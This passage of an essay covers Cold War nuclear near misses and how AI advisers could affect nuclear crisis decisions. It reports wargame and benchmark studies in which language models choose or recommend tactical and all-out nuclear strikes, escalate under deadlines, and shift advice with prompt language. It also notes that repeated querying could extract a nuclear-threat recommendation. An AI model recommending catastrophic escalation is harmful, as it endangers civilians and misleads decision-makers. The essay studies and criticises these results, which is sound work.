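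Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, not five, and radar had not confirmed the attack. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* adds that he knew the system had flaws and decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

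Petrov could not launch anything himself, and the computer had automatically alerted general staff headquarters to the alarm. Pavel Podvig, who reconstructed the June 1980 alarms, explains in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that several higher command centres would have assessed the warning. Ground radars would have found no missiles. Even if the leaders had believed the warning, Podvig thinks they would first have issued a preliminary command, which only allowed the system to transmit a launch order, and would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

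Other evidence makes this last safeguard less certain. The National Security Archive (2025) published a report on Warsaw Pact military thinking in which the CIA concluded that Soviet doctrine included launch on warning and strongly favoured striking first if nuclear war seemed imminent. Podvig is more specific about the procedure and argues that the Soviet Union could not in practice launch that quickly. We cannot tell from either account what frightened leaders would have done that night.

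According to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), Petrov believed that nobody above him would have contradicted a report of an attack. If he was right, confirming the alarm would have done serious damage, because his superiors would have thought that an experienced officer and a computer agreed, when the officer knew only what the computer had shown him. Petrov became an independent check by trusting his own reasoning about how a war would start. He deserves credit for reducing the danger, but he was probably not the last barrier to war.

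### Leonard Perroots and Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed unusual activity among Soviet air units in East Germany. One message suggested that a squadron was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried before.

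In *End of Tour Report Addendum*, Perroots (1989) recalled telling his commander, General Billy Minter, that this was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter, who made the decision, asked whether to raise the readiness of the real forces. Perroots advised watching carefully but said there was too little evidence to justify raising it.

According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), American officers would usually have matched the Soviet alert, if only to show that they were watching. Soviet commanders who already suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack might then have taken the real alert as proof. In a reply to Perroots, two senior CIA officials accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

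After Perroots wrote his memorandum, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode and concluded in 1990 that the exercise might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". It commended him for avoiding escalation but found that he had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", according to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015). Better intelligence might not have helped. According to signals intelligence, the Soviet alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons, and a commander who knew that might have been more inclined to match the alert.

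Many checks would have remained if Minter had raised the alert. The alert might not have led to an attack, and political leaders on both sides would have had to make further decisions before using nuclear weapons. The Soviet leadership was also probably not close to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) used archives from former Warsaw Pact countries to argue that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise concealed an attack and never considered striking first. He also argued that RYaN, the intelligence programme that was supposed to have alarmed them, was still little more than a research project.

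Miles's evidence is strongest on the leadership in Moscow, while Perroots worried about air units in East Germany and Poland. Both could be right if some commanders prepared for a nuclear war that their political leaders did not expect. The record remains incomplete. In 2025 the National Security Archive reported that the State Department had removed Perroots's memorandum and related papers from its official online history, after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original.

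### What a near miss can prove

Historians can study only crises that did not end in nuclear war. A full-scale war might have destroyed the archives and killed the witnesses, so survivors should expect a somewhat reassuring history even if the risk was high. But a smaller nuclear war would have left plenty of historians, so its absence is some evidence about the risk.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, but this record is not very precise evidence of the annual risk. If the chance of nuclear use had been 5 per cent every year, the probability of going 81 years without it would have been less than 2 per cent. With an annual chance of 1 per cent, the probability would have been 44 per cent, and with 0.1 per cent, 92 per cent. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it cannot distinguish well between a 1 per cent risk and one ten times smaller.

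The same reasoning applies to near misses. If each of ten near misses had carried a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been one in 1,024. At 10 per cent each, it would have been about 35 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore evidence against the most dramatic descriptions of these events, but it does not show that they were safe.

Stories about one saviour are also easy to tell afterwards. Petrov could describe what he felt and decided, but a general who would have rejected the alarm ten minutes later has no decision to describe, because the alarm never reached him. The same problem affects claims about Vasily Arkhipov on the submarine B-59. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) warns that many of the most famous Cold War anecdotes are inaccurate. Secrecy creates the opposite bias, because officials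 have hidden some dangerous incidents for decades and historians cannot count the ones that are still secret.

The case for luck rests on circumstances that nobody designed. In March 1980 Soviet submarines launched four missiles in a training exercise, and at first it seemed that one might be heading for the United States. Less than three months later, the faulty chip made American screens show submarine missiles that did not exist. If both had happened on the same night, the sensors would have confirmed that missiles were in the air. Sagan thinks that such a coincidence, or a serious political crisis, could have led officers to launch bombers or worse. Perroots was also lucky that he knew too little to be more alarmed.

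The argument that the systems are robust is that the alarms were stopped early. In the 18 months to June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and 147 about possible threats. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference with the president. People dealt with ambiguous signals every day, usually with several checks remaining. Leaders who are prepared to wait can also recognize a false alarm when no missiles arrive.

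The second case is more convincing for a technical fault in peacetime, when operators have independent sensors and good reasons to doubt a sudden attack. It is weaker in a crisis, when everyone may already expect an attack and interpret new information accordingly. Sagan gave the Cold War military organisations credit while leaving room for luck. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that "they performed with more success than we should have reasonably expected".

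## What AI advisers change

An AI system that advises a leader in a crisis has no power to refuse, so it can restrain the leader only by persuasion, as a human adviser would. It adds an independent check if it detects mistakes that the other advisers miss. If it works from the same faulty data as the other advisers, or if they all consulted the same system, it may be another source of common-cause failure.

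Most of the research is about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. American national security agencies have begun to use them, and developers are building versions to help senior officials plan, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025). The paper describes a hypothetical staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. The commander would then choose from a list the model had helped write.

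### Nuclear crises between models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries in a wargame and found that all five were prone to sudden escalation. Researchers have since studied what makes such escalation more or less likely.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced what it would do, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

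In war games between AI models, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the available actions involved some kind of concession, and no model chose any of them. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games, and Gemini was the only model to choose it deliberately, in one game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. A rule that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents and miscommunication, turned both choices into all-out war.

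GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those matches against other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight matches. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. But if the effect is real, officials who tested the model only on problems without a deadline might wrongly conclude that it would be cautious in a crisis.

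The game's rules probably explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more violent action usually gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that simply played well would therefore escalate and have little reason to make concessions.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing advice. Eight models recommended a course of action to a named country in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. The researchers asked each model every version of each question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

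Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of these answers. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model. The average share was 31 per cent when the models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different forces and doctrines.

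When asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not discover this inconsistency. Someone who wanted support for a nuclear threat could also exploit it by asking repeatedly. If a model had a one in five chance of recommending the threat each time, the chance of getting that answer at least once in five attempts would be about two in three. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, so a consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one.

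The models could not recommend consulting an ally, negotiating on conditions or asking for more information, which are common ways for human advisers to slow a crisis. The researchers also had no human answers for comparison, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model is more hawkish than a general. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. They found that models could be more aggressive than the experts, but their game had no nuclear options.

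### Changing the language or the instructions

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt could change a model's advice. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional nuclear-armed country, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win and a nuclear launch would bring immediate victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians. Touchent ran three scenarios 30 times per model in each of four languages: English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

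In one scenario Alpha was so far ahead that it would win without launching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of the English runs and 17 per cent of the Japanese ones.

The language of the reasoning seemed to matter more than the language of the question. In a further test of the first scenario, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. The 93 per cent is surprising, because Sonnet had launched only 40 per cent of the time without the instruction to reason in English.

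Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. Sonnet often mentioned moral harms or civilian deaths in its Japanese answers, and did so less in English. Another Claude model had translated the prompts, so small differences in wording may have contributed to the main result. Whatever the cause, a government could hardly rely on an adviser whose recommendation to destroy a country depended on the language it reasoned in.

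Elbaum and Panter used this kind of sensitivity to make a model more cautious. They repeated part of the 2024 wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, which played eight countries over 14 simulated days. They ran each version ten times and scored every action by how escalatory it was. When they told the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, the average score fell by 57 per cent and the nuclear attacks stopped. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent.

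Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well. Staff who can add an instruction to look for ways to de-escalate can also delete it or replace it with an instruction to find a way to win.

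### What a game can show about real advice

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results. In Payne's games without deadlines it was so restrained that other models took advantage of it. Jensen and colleagues found that it almost never recommended nuclear use. In Touchent's study it launched in at least 93 per cent of the runs in every scenario and language. Its behaviour in one game did not reliably predict its behaviour in another, and may be even less useful for predicting the advice it would give in a real crisis.

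Games are still useful for finding weaknesses. They have shown that a deadline, a choice of language or a second attempt can change a model's recommendation, and any of these might arise in a real crisis. A government thinking of buying such a system would want to know this before relying on it.

Games cannot show how often a model would recommend an attack to a real government. A working system would have classified data and its own instructions, and staff would edit its answers before a president saw them. Models may also respond differently to an obvious game. Touchent presented the task as a board game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently. None of these studies measured whether a human leader would have followed the advice.

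### Several models and one mistake

Suppose the president's staff, the Pentagon and an allied government all consult the same model, and it recommends a strike. Their agreement would be little more evidence for a strike than one opinion. In the formula for layered checks, the shared model would increase c, the chance that a common cause defeats all the checks.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs, and in 27 of the 28 pairs the two gave significantly different patterns of answers about escalation. But two models that recommend nuclear threats at different rates overall might still both recommend one in a crisis where it would be a terrible idea.

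Touchent's results suggest that this could happen. Five models from five developers, in the United States, France and China, launched in at least 68 per cent of the runs in every scenario and language, even when Alpha would have won anyway. These results do not prove that the models share a flaw. The rules made launching the surest way to win, so the models may only have been following instructions. But a real leader might also tell advisers to find a way to win and leave out the reasons for restraint. Asking a second or third model might then produce no objection.

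Different models can also rely on the same false information. Dumbacher thinks the main danger of using AI in nuclear systems is that it will feed inaccurate information into intelligence or command networks. She also warns that faked videos could mislead leaders during a crisis. If one model summarised such a video in an intelligence report and a second model assessed the report, the second assessment would look like confirmation.

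### Deference to a machine

A human decision can become a formality if the person making it usually accepts the machine's recommendation. Psychologists call this automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report a problem, these students missed it 41 per cent of the time, while students without a computer missed 3 per cent of the same problems. When the computer told them to do something that the instruments showed was wrong, they did it about 65 per cent of the time.

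In a follow-up study published in 2000, pairs of people made these errors as often as people working alone. Training participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but they still overlooked problems that the computer had not reported. Under shared-key rules, a second officer may therefore add little protection if both officers rely on the same screen.

Students in a simulator may defer to machines more than experienced officers would, and some people trust machines too little. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. Training might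 therefore help, but a short course could lead officials to trust the system too much.

Deference to an AI model is most dangerous when a leader is unsure what is happening. A president determined to attack is unlikely to defer to a model that advises against it, but he could cite one that agrees with him. An adviser who objected would then have to explain why the model was wrong, perhaps without knowing how it reached its answer.

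### Less time to ask questions

Faster analysis could give people more time to think. If a model took one minute to assess a warning that used to take officers ten, the president would have nine more minutes to decide. But a government might instead attack sooner, especially if it thought the enemy had a similar system. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that an AI system's speed can be a weakness in a crisis, because leaders often need to slow events down until tempers cool.

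A human decision may be a weak check when there is no time to question a machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the plane as an incoming missile. The crew themselves decided to fire, but they had only about a minute to decide and very little chance to discover the mistake.

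Officers with less time would also have less opportunity to check a model's answer, and might defer to it more. If Payne's result for GPT-5.2 applied outside his game, the deadline might also make the answer more aggressive.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on that commitment in government, describes it as ensuring that only humans can make the decision. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having made some promise of this kind.

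Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should maintain human control over AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reported that both governments then issued written statements announcing a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries.

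After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This broader agreement would cover conventional attacks as well as nuclear ones. But Bessent was speaking in a CNBC interview, and AsiaOne cites no written text. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

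Bessent's wording does not specify which operations are major or what a person must do to be involved. An officer with ten seconds to cancel a computer-planned strike would arguably be involved. Other governments would also struggle to check whether a country was keeping its promise, because they cannot inspect the software in its command centres.

The nuclear promises are clearer, but they don't specify how many people must take part in the decision. The president's sole authority already satisfies the 2024 statement, because the president is human. A law requiring the consent of three officials would satisfy it too, but the statement itself gives nobody a right to refuse.

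A government could keep the 2024 promise while automating every step after the president's order. That might reduce the risk of an unauthorised launch, but it would also remove the officers who might ask why the president wanted to attack. The 2022 review is stricter because it also requires humans to take part in informing the president and carrying out the decision, though the officers involved must still carry out a lawful order.

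### How AI could help restraint

AI could make some false alarms easier to recognise. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge whether a satellite system was reporting a real attack. A model could compare such a report with radar data, the position of the sun, and the number of missiles a real attack would probably involve, and it would do this equally fast at any hour.

Human crews also misread accurate information. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly shown the plane climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. A system that detected the contradiction and warned the captain might have prevented the attack.

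Building a reliable AI system for nuclear warning would be difficult. Dumbacher points out that good training data are hard to produce. Engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to rely on test launches, simulations and past false alarms. A model that learned to dismiss unusual signals might also dismiss a real attack. An AI system would work best as a check if it received data directly from the sensors, so that an error elsewhere in the warning system could not also distort its output.

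A leader could also ask a model for arguments against a plan that human advisers might withhold to protect their careers. In October 1962, a model given the Soviet missiles' measurements might have challenged General LeMay's claim that the missiles would disappear into the woods. It would have had no information about the tactical nuclear weapons that American intelligence had missed, but it might have raised the possibility if someone had asked what the intelligence could have left out.

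A model instructed to argue against every plan will produce objections to good plans as well as bad ones, so a president may learn to ignore its objections. A president who has already chosen war can also change the instructions or stop using the model.

This kind of analysis may be more useful to people outside the president's staff. An allied government deciding whether to open its bases, or a congressional committee considering a vote on war, could use its own model and intelligence to test the president's claims. A model might help it find weak assumptions in hours rather than the days its staff would have needed. The analysis would matter most where the ally or Congress could refuse, since the president could ignore even an excellent objection from anyone without that power.
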